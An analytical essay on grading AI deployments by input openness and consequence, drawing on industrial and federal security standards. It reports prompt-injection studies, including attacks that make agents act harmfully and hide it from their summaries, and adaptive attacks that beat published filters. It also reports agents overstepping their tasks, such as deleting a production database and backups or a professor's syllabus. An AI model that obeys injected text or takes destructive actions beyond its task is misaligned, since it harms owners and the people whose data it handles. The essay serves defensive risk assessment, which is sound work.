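| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means and general skills | Manufacturing |
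| 3 | Sophisticated attackers who know industrial systems | Energy and water supply |
| 4 | States with extensive resources | Nuclear and military systems |

IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020) requires engineers to divide the system into *zones*, which are groups of equipment, joined by *conduits*, which carry the communication between them. The engineers then assess the risk and set a target level for each zone and conduit, rather than one level for the whole plant. In the chemical plant from the previous section, the office computers might be one zone and the emergency shutdown system another. If only one tightly restricted conduit leads from the offices towards the shutdown system, an attacker who takes over an office computer must still get through that conduit to reach the shutdown system.

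The standard distinguishes three levels. The *target* level is what the risk assessment calls for, the *capability* level is what a product can provide if set up properly, and the *achieved* level is what the running system actually provides. SEQRED notes that the manufacturer declares the capability level, but the achieved level is the one to verify. A controller with a capability level of 3 won't achieve level 3 if nobody changes its factory password.

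This distinction applies to language models. If a developer reports that a model resists nearly all the prompt injections in some test, that result is closer to a capability level. The owner of (d) can't infer from it what level an assistant with access to a mailbox, a calendar and a payment system will achieve.

### Why IEC 62443 keeps a vector

Each level in IEC 62443 is a list of seven ratings, or a vector. The ratings cover identification and authentication, control of what users may do, system integrity, data confidentiality, restriction of data flows, timely response to events, and availability. In that order, engineers might set this target for the shutdown zone:

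target = (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3).

The confidentiality rating is only 1 because the pressure in a tank is hardly a secret. Integrity is 3 because a false pressure reading could kill someone. Suppose a manufacturer offers a controller with

capability = (3, 3, 2, 2, 3, 2, 3).

The controller is inadequate because it falls short of the target on integrity. It exceeds the target on confidentiality, but this does little good. Comparing the two vectors by a single number would not reveal the shortfall, since both have a highest rating of 3 and both add up to 18.

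FIPS 199 gives a similar example, a control system that distributes electricity to a military installation. The sensor data are not confidential, but they rate high for integrity and availability, so the whole system is high-impact. The agency then starts from the full high baseline, which includes secrecy controls, and must justify removing any control.

NIST justifies its rule by arguing that the three kinds of loss depend on each other, and that one usually leads to the others eventually. In its electricity example, the managers raise the confidentiality rating from low to moderate because the system also holds information about its own workings. An attacker who steals a password from the system can then change its settings.

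Both arguments are sound, and the choice depends on the rating's purpose. One number is enough to choose a starting package of controls, but an engineer deciding whether a particular product is suitable needs the vector. For (d), a vector would record that a leak could be serious, while an outage would only mean the owner answers mail by hand.

Levels based on the attacker depend on skill being scarce, which is a weakness. Prompt injection may require no more than a well-written email, so an amateur could get past protections that looked adequate against experts in industrial equipment. AI also makes technical skill easier to obtain. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that it can help attackers find vulnerabilities and launch attacks on a larger scale. A deployer who picks level 2 because they expect only amateur attackers should probably check what amateurs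 can now do.

### Common Criteria and the depth of examination

The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The manufacturer writes a *security target*, a document describing what the product protects, against which threats and under what assumptions. A laboratory then checks the product against that document.

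The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1 the laboratory mainly tests whether the security functions work as described. At EAL4 it also studies the design and at least some of the source code. At EAL7 the developer must supply a formal, mathematical verification of the design.

These levels measure how deeply the laboratory examined the product, not how strong the product is. The security target describes what the product protects against. In 2002 Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000, based on requirements for well-managed systems whose users were not hostile. A buyer who saw only "EAL4" might reasonably have thought that Windows 2000 could withstand determined attackers, but the evaluation had not established that.

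Depth and strength overlap somewhat. At higher levels the laboratory must look for weaknesses that a more capable attacker could exploit, so a product with obvious ones should fail. But the laboratory still works within the threats and assumptions that the security target lists.

The abuse filter from the first section could pass a thorough examination and still miss an attack. Suppose a laboratory proves mathematically that the filter blocks every message containing a word on its list. The stranger's polite request for invoices would still get through because it contains none of those words. A simple rule against sending attachments to new addresses would keep the assistant from sending the invoices, even if nobody had examined the rule closely. The owner would have less reason to trust the rule, though, until someone had.

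A long safety report or a large number of test prompts shows that the testers worked hard, but it does not prove that an AI system is secure. To judge the system's security, one needs to know how many of the attacks succeeded, how good they were, and whether the testers could adapt them after each failure.

### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is adapting its controls to AI through *overlays*. An overlay adjusts a set of controls for a particular technology or setting. It can select controls, modify them, add guidance, and fill in values that the general catalogue leaves open. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five:

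- using and adapting generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
- using a single agent;
- using several agents that work together;
- security controls for AI developers.

The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until October 2026, when it was renamed after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays are at an early stage. As of 20 October 2026, NIST listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay from January 2026, which was meant to lead to a first public draft.

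Four of the five overlays cover types of use, and one language model could fall under several. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* counts classification services and automated business decisions as predictive AI, which seems to fit the landlord's repair tool in (a). The shop's chatbot in (b) is an assistant, and (d) is a single agent. The prescription tool in (c) is harder to place because it makes an automated decision and then carries it out.

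An agency that combined an overlay with the baseline for its system's impact level would already have a kind of two-axis scheme, with the damage from a breach on one axis and the type of use on the other. But the overlays are meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. They aren't designed to address the Utah Medical Licensing Board's objection to automatic renewals, which would apply even if nobody ever attacked the software.

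### OWASP's levels and AWS's scopes

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, has released version 1.0 of its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* and is working on version 1.01. The standard has 191 requirements in 12 chapters and defines three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that face customers, handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most systems in live use. Level 3 is for safety-critical systems, critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks.

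OWASP describes its levels as the "depth of security assurance", which sounds like the Common Criteria. But a higher level also adds more advanced controls, so the number combines how much an assessor checks with how much protection there is. This is reasonable for a checklist, but "Level 3" is not a measure of resistance to attack. For example, one requirement is that an agent's login credentials change on a defined schedule. An assessor can easily verify this, but it doesn't stop a prompt injection that arrives while the credentials are valid.

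OWASP says an organisation should choose its level based on its system's risk profile. Assessing that risk is the hardest step, and the standard deliberately includes no method for it.

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, sorts uses by who owns the model and its data. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which is company guidance rather than a formal standard, has five scopes:

1. An employee uses a public AI service, such as a chat website.
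2. The organisation buys business software with AI features built in.
3. It builds its own application on another company's model.
4. It fine-tunes another company's model with its own data.
5. It trains a model from scratch.

The scope helps identify who can apply a safeguard, though it is of little use for judging how dangerous a use is. In scope 1, the customer can't change the model or the application, and mostly controls only what to type into it. In scope 3, the customer can control which data reach the model. AWS considers this control essential because the model can't enforce access permissions on the data it receives. If an application puts all of a company's invoices into the model's input, it can't rely on the model to show each person only the ones they're allowed to see. AWS recommends checking permissions and filtering the data before they reach the model. It also recommends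 its own filtering product, so it isn't a neutral adviser, but following its advice about permissions doesn't require buying anything.

For scopes 4 and 5, AWS has a rule much like NIST's. An organisation should classify a model at the highest sensitivity of any data used to train it, and only people cleared for that data should be able to use the model.

### The four examples under each scheme

The table applies the federal impact levels and the three AI schemes to the four examples. The ratings are illustrative and assume that each organisation built its own application on a rented model, and that (d) belongs to the purchasing officer.

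| Use | Federal impact level | NIST overlay | OWASP level | AWS scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Repair tool | Low | Predictive AI | 1 | 3 |
| (b) Shop chatbot | Low | Assistant | 2 | 3 |
| (c) Prescription tool | High | Predictive AI or single agent | 3 | 3 |
| (d) Email assistant | Moderate | Single agent | 2 | 3 |

AWS's matrix puts all four uses in the same scope. OWASP gives the chatbot and the email assistant the same level, although only the email assistant can send a company's documents to a stranger. OWASP's chapter on agents would apply only to the email assistant (d), so the two uses would get different checks despite having the same level. NIST's overlays separate these two uses best, because they distinguish assistants from agents.

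People who work on AI security also see gaps here. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, whose priorities included technical standards with measurable security baselines. They ranked frameworks for controlling what agents are permitted to do third in importance. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services. Several others work at RAND, a research institute, which arranged an independent review.

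If the purchasing officer changes one setting so that the assistant reads mail only from colleagues, strangers can no longer write to it directly. This removes the easiest attack, but every rating in the assistant's row stays the same. An engineer using IEC 62443 would have to reconsider the target level for the conduit into the inbox, because the change affects who can attack through it.

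## How can input openness be graded, and why does it matter?

A useful grade of input openness should change if a company adds a free-text box to the prescription questionnaire in (c), or if the email assistant in (d) accepts mail only from colleagues. The previous sections gave these two uses the same ratings with or without those changes.

### Form, tasks and authors

Openness has three parts, and a deployer can change each one separately. The *form* of the input may be a menu, a structured field such as a date, or free text. The *range of tasks* may be a single job or anything a person asks. The *authors* are all the people who can write something the model reads, including those who wrote the documents and web pages it opens while working.

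Who can write a model's input is the easiest part of input openness to overlook. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes an attacker who types prompts into a model from one who controls content the model may read later, such as a web page, PDF, email or support ticket. The second attacker may never have used the product.

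The two-axis scheme combines the three parts into three grades:

- Low: fixed fields from controlled sources.
- Medium: free text from known users on one task.
- High: any request from anyone, or content written by strangers.

If a use takes in several kinds of input, we grade it by the most open kind, since an attacker needs only one way in. The table grades the four examples and adds a fifth invented one, a tool that reads invoices.

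| Use | Form | Tasks | Authors | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Repair tool | Menus | Ranking repairs | Staff | Low |
| (b) Shop chatbot | Free text | Whatever customers ask | Anyone | High |
| (c) Prescription tool | Fixed questionnaire | Renewals | Patients with a prescription | Low |
| (d) Email assistant | Free text, attachments | Whatever the inbox contains | The owner and strangers | High |
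| Invoice reader | Documents in a usual layout | Extracting payment details | Suppliers | High |

Low seems the right grade for (c), though this is debatable. The patient can only choose between answers that the company wrote, so they cannot give the model new text to interpret. But unlike the landlord's staff, a patient is not a controlled source, and one who wants the drug may deny having side effects. That false answer is a problem for the medical checks. If the company adds the free-text box, the grade rises to medium.

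The invoice reader is more open than it looks. Employees upload only one kind of document, and the tool only extracts the supplier, amount, due date and bank account, but suppliers write the invoices, and anybody can send a company an invoice. Most invoices have room for a description or a note, and a PDF can contain text that isn't visible on the page. A structured record can therefore be as open as an email if a stranger fills in one of its text fields.

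The colleagues-only setting in (d) has a similar gap, because colleagues forward mail from outside and quote it in their replies. Unless other software strips that text out, a stranger's text can still reach the assistant through a colleague, so the openness grade should stay high rather than drop to medium.

### Why text can steer a model

Prompt injection comes in two forms. In a *direct* injection, the person using the model tries to override the deployer's instructions. In an *indirect* injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. The shop's chatbot mainly faces direct attacks, while the email assistant and the invoice reader face indirect ones.

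Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. When a website looks up a customer's name in a database, a well-written program sends the command and the name separately, so the database treats the name as data even if the customer typed a command into the box. A language model instead receives the deployer's instructions, the owner's request and the stranger's email as one long sequence of text. Developers insert markers to show where each part begins, and they train the model to give some parts priority over others. The model usually follows these priorities, but it learned to do so from examples, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will.

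The exact boundary would also be hard to define. Many emails contain instructions that the owner wants the assistant to follow, such as a colleague's request for a signed form by Friday. A rule to ignore every instruction in an email would make the assistant nearly useless. Whether it should obey a particular instruction depends on who sent it and what the owner would want.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which gives design advice for agents, describes prompt injection as a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all language models. The attack is also easy to repeat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target, and reach every assistant that summarises it.

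### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people were invited to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios, for a total prize of $40,000. In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary job, and the contestant controlled one piece of text that it would read, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final answer. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an assistant that was checking for urgent mail to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

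The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate, so contestants did not exhaust the weaknesses of even the strongest models during the contest.

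Many of the paper's authors work for companies whose models were in the contest, but the contestants did not know which model they were attacking. A more important limitation is that contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A stranger writing to the assistant in (d) would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, though real attackers may get more than one turn.

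A rate per attempt can look reassuringly small. If q is the chance that one attempt succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 0.5% and 200 emails, this is about 63%. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, though, and real ones aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark of the same model by the security company Gray Swan, in which "very strong" attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. From the first-attempt rate, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The results are lower probably because some situations resist almost every attack while others fail after a few attempts. Even so, an attacker was more than ten times as likely to succeed with 100 attempts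 as with one.

Opus 4.5 has an attack success rate of 0.5% in the competition and 4.7% on the benchmark. The competition figure includes every failed attempt by every contestant, while the benchmark starts with attacks chosen for their strength. A model's attack success rate is defined only for a stated attacker, so neither figure is its "true" rate.

The setting matters as well. The table compares results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, with the earlier figures for Opus 4.5.

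| Model and setting | First attempt | After repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| The same interface, with added safeguards | Not reported | 57.1% within 200 |

A deployer who read only the coding row would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had solved the problem. VentureBeat later reported that an adaptive attacking tool defeated Claude Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts at coding, or 2.09% with safeguards. These results look worse than those for Opus 4.6, but the difference may only reflect better attacks.

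OpenAI's results show a large gap between direct and indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for a newer model, which imply failure rates of 0.01% on direct attacks and 2.87% on indirect ones. The two kinds of test use different attacks, so the ratio between their failure rates is not very meaningful. Still, the gap suggests that deployers should worry more about content strangers can place where a model will read it than about what users type.

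Even a failed attack can make a model worse at its task. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, classified 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised on average across a range of models, some of them old or small. It also found that GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of tasks without an attack and 62.6% when the material contained one, a drop that an owner might never be able to explain.

### Published defences against an adaptive attacker

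In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested 12 published defences. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers argue that the original tests were too easy, because they mostly reused a fixed list of known attacks or ran general-purpose attack software that nobody had adapted to the defence. A real attacker can study the defence first and change the attack whenever it fails.

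The researchers therefore used *adaptive* attackers, meaning attackers who adjust to the defence in front of them. Some were programs that proposed an attack, scored the result and tried again. Others were people, in an online competition with more than 500 participants. The 12 defences were of four kinds:

- Wording that reminds the model of its real task. Two of these let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, and more than 95% of adaptive ones.
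- Training on examples of attacks. One model went from 2% to 96%.
- Filters that inspect text for signs of an attack. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters, and 71% of the time against the other.
- Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about. One failed 76% of the time even when the attacking program knew nothing about it, and 95% when the program did.

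On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human contestants, taken together, in all of them.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger with an email account would lack. Nasr and colleagues gave them large computing budgets, and the program attacking the filters could see each filter's confidence score after every attempt. The study tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort an ordinary criminal would need. The researchers still recommend filters for stopping unsophisticated attacks, since they take few resources to run.

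The results justify one grading rule: a use becomes less open only when something outside the model limits what text can reach it. A filter or a firmly worded instruction does not lower openness, because strangers can still write what the model reads.

### Requests that nobody planned for

Most people who type something unexpected into a chatbot mean no harm. A customer of the shop in (b) who wants wider shoes might mention numb toes and ask whether it could be diabetes. Another might ask whether the law entitles them to a refund. The shop did not build its chatbot to give medical or legal advice, but the model will probably answer anyway.

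The best public evidence on what people ask comes from general chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. About 5.7% of messages concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care, 4.2% concerned programming, and 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. The study had no separate category for legal advice, so those questions are spread among its other categories. The figures are well over a year old and cover only ChatGPT's consumer plans.

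A system's *operational profile* is the range of inputs it receives in use and how often each occurs. A deployer can't simply reuse the profile of another company's product, because different products attract different questions. For example, Chawla, Singh and colleagues, in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, cite usage data from Anthropic in which coding and related work dominate.

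A shop's chatbot would get far fewer health questions than ChatGPT does. But if its rate were a hundredth of ChatGPT's and it received 10,000 messages a month, about six of them would still be questions on health, body care or fitness. Over a year, someone would probably ask one where a wrong answer could matter.

Chawla and colleagues offer some evidence that health and law are poor subjects for unplanned use. They asked six language models to rate the risks and benefits of using AI for various occupational tasks, with an expert overseeing the work. The models rated the risks as greater than the benefits in 99 of 108 health care and law occupations. Ratings by language models are weak evidence about the real world, but these were for supervised use, and the customer with numb toes has no expert checking the output.

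These stray requests are easier to handle than attacks because customers do not change their questions to get around a safeguard, so a deployer can use the logs to see which requests occur and estimate how often. An instruction to discuss only shoes, opening hours and returns may keep the model from answering most of them, though it would do little against someone determined to get past it. Testing a wide range of requests is still much harder than testing a menu.

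### Restricting what gets in

The simplest way to reduce openness is a fixed schema, a list of permitted fields with permitted values. The landlord's repair tool in (a) has one. For the invoice reader, ordinary software could take the amount, date and account number from a standard electronic form, reject anything in the wrong format and discard the notes, so that the model would never read a supplier's sentences.

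Information that does not fit the schema is lost. A tenant who would have written that the boiler bangs only after midnight has to choose "heating fault", so the plumber arrives without that detail. The invoice reader would miss a note that half the goods are still on their way. Someone has to find out later what was left out, and if this happens often, the company might do better to accept free text and put its safeguards elsewhere.

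A second method is to limit who can write the input. In its Rule of Two for agents, Meta describes an email assistant that processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, and a programming agent that filters everything it reads according to who wrote it. People have to spend time reviewing cases where the programming agent's filter has wrongly blocked something.

How much usefulness an assistant loses by reading only trusted senders' messages depends on where the valuable messages come from. An assistant that arranges meetings within one office loses little by ignoring outsiders, while a salesperson's assistant that can't read mail from new customers loses much of its purpose. Harmful text can also still arrive from trusted senders, since criminals take over accounts and honest colleagues forward messages. Natanzi and Tang list provenance labels among the other defences.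 These labels record where text came from but do not keep it out, so they help only if other software uses them, for example to stop the assistant from sending attachments after it reads a stranger's message.

### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

The third method lets the text in but keeps it away from the part of the system that decides what to do. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs of this kind after finding that one family of similar attacks worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models. They concluded that better training of individual models would not be enough.

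Suppose the owner of (d) asks the assistant to find the meeting time in Anna's latest email and add it to the calendar. An isolating design could handle this as follows.

1. A planning model reads the owner's request and nothing else. It writes a short plan: open Anna's latest email, extract a time, create a calendar entry.
2. A reading model receives the email. It has no tools, so it cannot send or change anything, and it returns only a time.
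3. Ordinary software checks that the result really is a time and puts it in the calendar. The planning model never sees the email.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward some invoices, only the reading model receives it, and that model can't forward them. An attacker could still make the model return the wrong time, so the design limits the damage but doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

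This resembles the zones in IEC 62443, where engineers set a separate target for each part of a plant. The reading model has high openness but can do almost nothing, while the planning model can do a good deal but reads only what the owner writes.

The main drawback is that this design limits tasks where the next step depends on what a stranger has written. The owner can't ask this assistant to deal with whatever Anna wants, because the planner would have to read her email to know what that is. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues tested one such design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking jobs, compared with 84% for an undefended system, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks that would otherwise have worked. That loss seems acceptable for an assistant with access to a bank account,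 though it would be higher for someone who mainly responds to strangers at work.

### If openness is what makes these models useful

A critic could object that restricting input to menus and fixed fields removes the reason for using a language model, since computer programs could handle those decades ago. People pay for a system that can read an untidy email and work out what to do about it.

This is largely true for (d). Someone who wants help with a full inbox wants help with strangers' messages too, and a deployer can't reduce the openness much without spoiling the product. Such a use is still permissible with a high grade, but protection has to come mainly from limits on what the assistant can do.

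For many other uses, much of the openness serves no purpose. The shop in (b) benefits when customers can describe what they want in their own words, but not when its chatbot can also write poems or explain tax law. The shop could use the model only to match each question to one of 200 answers that staff have approved. The input would still be highly open, because customers could type anything, but the model could no longer offer a diagnosis to a customer who mentioned numb toes. Customers would sometimes get an answer that was slightly off the point.

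The value of free text is therefore a reason to grade the openness of form, tasks and authors separately. A deployer can often allow free text while restricting the tasks and who can write the input.

### If better models solve the problem

Another objection is that openness matters only because current models are easily manipulated, and that the next few generations will fix this. Some evidence supports this. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that Anthropic's larger models resisted better than its smaller ones, with attack success rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3%. When they reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. In September 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as its most robust model yet on a benchmark of 1,804 such attacks.

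The improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is probably smaller than it looks. Contestants had developed attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3 Pro was not in the contest. As Anthropic notes about its own benchmark, models that contestants have attacked tend to do worse because many of the attacks are tailored to them.

General ability doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks either. Across the competition's models, higher scores on a hard science test were associated with slightly fewer successful attacks, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The model family and its training seemed to matter more than ability.

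Chawla and colleagues argue that ordinary mistakes will decline as models improve, while risks from attackers may persist or even grow. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but it is plausible because attackers can use better models too, and owners give a more capable assistant more to read and more to do. The argument also implies that the two risks from openness, unplanned questions and attackers, will diverge. A better model may well give the customer with numb toes a sensible answer, so unplanned questions could matter less within a few years.

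According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. To make the input openness axis obsolete, a developer would need to show that a model resists attackers who adapt to it, in the setting where people will use it. A low success rate for earlier attacks doesn't show this. At OpenAI's October figure of 2.87%, an attacker would need about 35 attempts on average for one success. If a future model cut that rate to a hundredth, the average would rise to about 3,500, which anyone who can send bulk email could still manage.

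## How can consequence be graded when a model advises or acts?

An attacker who takes over the email assistant in (d) can do much less harm if the assistant can only save drafts than if it can send attachments. The consequence axis covers this difference.

To grade a use, an assessor considers the worst credible harm and asks:

- how severe it is;
- whether anyone can reverse it, and at what cost;
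- how many people it affects;
- how long it takes before someone notices;
- whether the people harmed chose the risk.

A delay in noticing a mistake matters because harm can build up in the meantime and many ways of undoing the mistake expire. Whether the people affected had a choice matters mostly in close cases. A customer who asks a chatbot about opening hours could have phoned the shop, but the clients whose invoices leak from (d) never agreed to the model's use.

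The two-axis scheme has three grades:

- Low: people notice the harm and can undo it cheaply.
- Medium: the harm is limited, or costly to undo.
- High: death, serious injury, a large loss, a loss of rights or an irreversible change.

The scheme counts a change as irreversible only if it does real damage that nobody can put right afterwards. Taken literally, the term would cover every sent email, including one that sends colleagues to the wrong meeting room, even though a second email would fix the problem.

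| Use | Worst credible harm | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears it | When someone notices | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Repair tool | An ordinary repair waits too long | Yes, by sending a plumber | A tenant, who did not choose the tool | Within days | Low |
| (b) Shop chatbot | A wasted trip or the wrong shoes | Mostly | A customer, who could have phoned | Soon | Low |
| (c) Prescription tool | A patient stays on a dangerous drug | Perhaps not | A patient, who may not know the danger | Perhaps after months | High |
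| (d) Email assistant | Confidential documents reach a criminal | No | The owner, and clients who had no say | Perhaps never | High |

The low grade for (a) depends on gas leaks being reported through the emergency telephone line. If they went through the menus instead, a bad ranking could kill someone. The grade for (d) is higher than the one the purchasing officer's assistant received under FIPS 199, which rates only the information in the inbox.

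### Reading, writing and undoing

The simplest way to limit what an agent can do is to let it read but not write. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to security incidents. It could read logs, post in the company's chat and create documents, but it couldn't edit or delete anything. Clinton's team estimates the worst case as scope times severity. For this agent, the worst the team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted chat channel.

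Reading can also cause harm. To open a web page, an agent sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and an attacker may trick the agent into adding private data to that address. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A simple read/write rule would have paused 18 of the 29 for approval. A rule that also treated web requests as possible leaks would have paused all 29, while raising approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs only from 1,895 to 1,904. All the recordings came from one model, so the result is weak evidence about other attacks.

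Waghmare and Sufi also sort actions into five classes by how well someone could recover from them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Searching the inbox | Act alone |
| Restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state, before any outsider has seen the change | Moving a message to another folder | Act, then notify |
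| Compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can open a shared folder | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Nothing works | Sending a confidential file to a stranger | Never act alone |

Deliberately sending content to an outsider always falls in the last class, because neither deleting the message nor resetting the agent makes the reader forget it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly separates an agent's own memory, which its operator can always roll back, from the agent's effects on the outside world, which are only partly reversible. Severity still has to be judged separately, since a harmless email to a customer falls in the same class as a leaked contract.

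Undoing an agent's change can also cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that an agent had changed, they erased whatever a colleague had added since. Merging the versions preserved the colleague's work if it was in a separate paragraph. If the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merging procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

Some actions are reversible only under certain conditions. *POLAR* (2026), another scheme for grading agents' actions, gives such an action its usual score while the condition holds and zero otherwise. Suppose an email service lets people recall a message within 30 seconds. If the owner of (d) checks the sent folder once a day, they will almost always see a bad message too late to recall it.

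Deleted data may be fully recovered too late to prevent harm. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent on a routine task deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. The agent had found an access token with blanket permissions, as Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* explains, and the hosting company later restored the data from off-site copies. By then, businesses had lost access to reservations they needed for the weekend. A deployer who relies on backups should check whether the agent can delete them too.

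### Tools with no clear worst case

The worst case is fairly obvious for a tool that can only pay approved suppliers, but not for one that controls a mouse and keyboard, because it can do almost anything the person at that computer could do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, draws a similar contrast between a tool for cryptocurrency transfers and a web browser, which can download a necessary file or malware.

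Clinton recommends removing the delete function from an agent's tools if the main worry is a deleted database. This works for narrow tools, but Clinton warns that an agent with access to an engineer's browser or command line could still delete the database.

Giving an agent a small task doesn't limit the damage it can do. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that was asked only to renumber pages but also deleted a year of lecture notes. The assessor should therefore grade an agent by its permissions rather than its assigned task.

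Permissions can still understate what an agent can cause. In November 2025, Clinton's team moved the incident agent to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause of the fault before any person had arrived, then asked a second agent over the company chat to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so no harm resulted. But the original assessment had treated chat messages as just messages, when they can lead to code changes if another agent acts on them. An assessor has to account for the people and programs that are likely to do what the agent asks.

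### What deployed agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as opening a file) by customers' agents. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard.

These figures are only partly reassuring. The 0.8% of actions classified as irreversible amounts to about 8,000 in the sample. The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound, because the Claude model that did the classifying sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Involvement was also lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where developers often keep earlier versions of their work. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending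 an email to a customer, which the assistant in (d) might do many times a day.

Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels place 21.5% of 536 tools in the irreversible class and 62.1% in the class with no effect. Their figures count available tools, whereas Anthropic counted actions. For grading, which tools are available matters more than how often an agent uses each one, because consequence concerns the worst credible harm. The labels are not very reliable, though. When one of the two researchers rated 148 of the tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher.

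Agents' tools have been shifting from reading to acting. Stein classified 177,436 public tools and found that tools that could change something outside the model rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads may mostly reflect developers experimenting, but the number of tool packages that could make payments also grew, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In other high-stakes occupations, the tools mostly handled less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions, so the tool in (c) would go further than most.

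Some companies also record how often people reject what an agent proposes. Techstrong IT reports figures from Fixify, an IT automation company, showing that analysts rejected 27% of proposed actions at first and still rejected 16% later. The agents may have improved, or the analysts may have become less careful.

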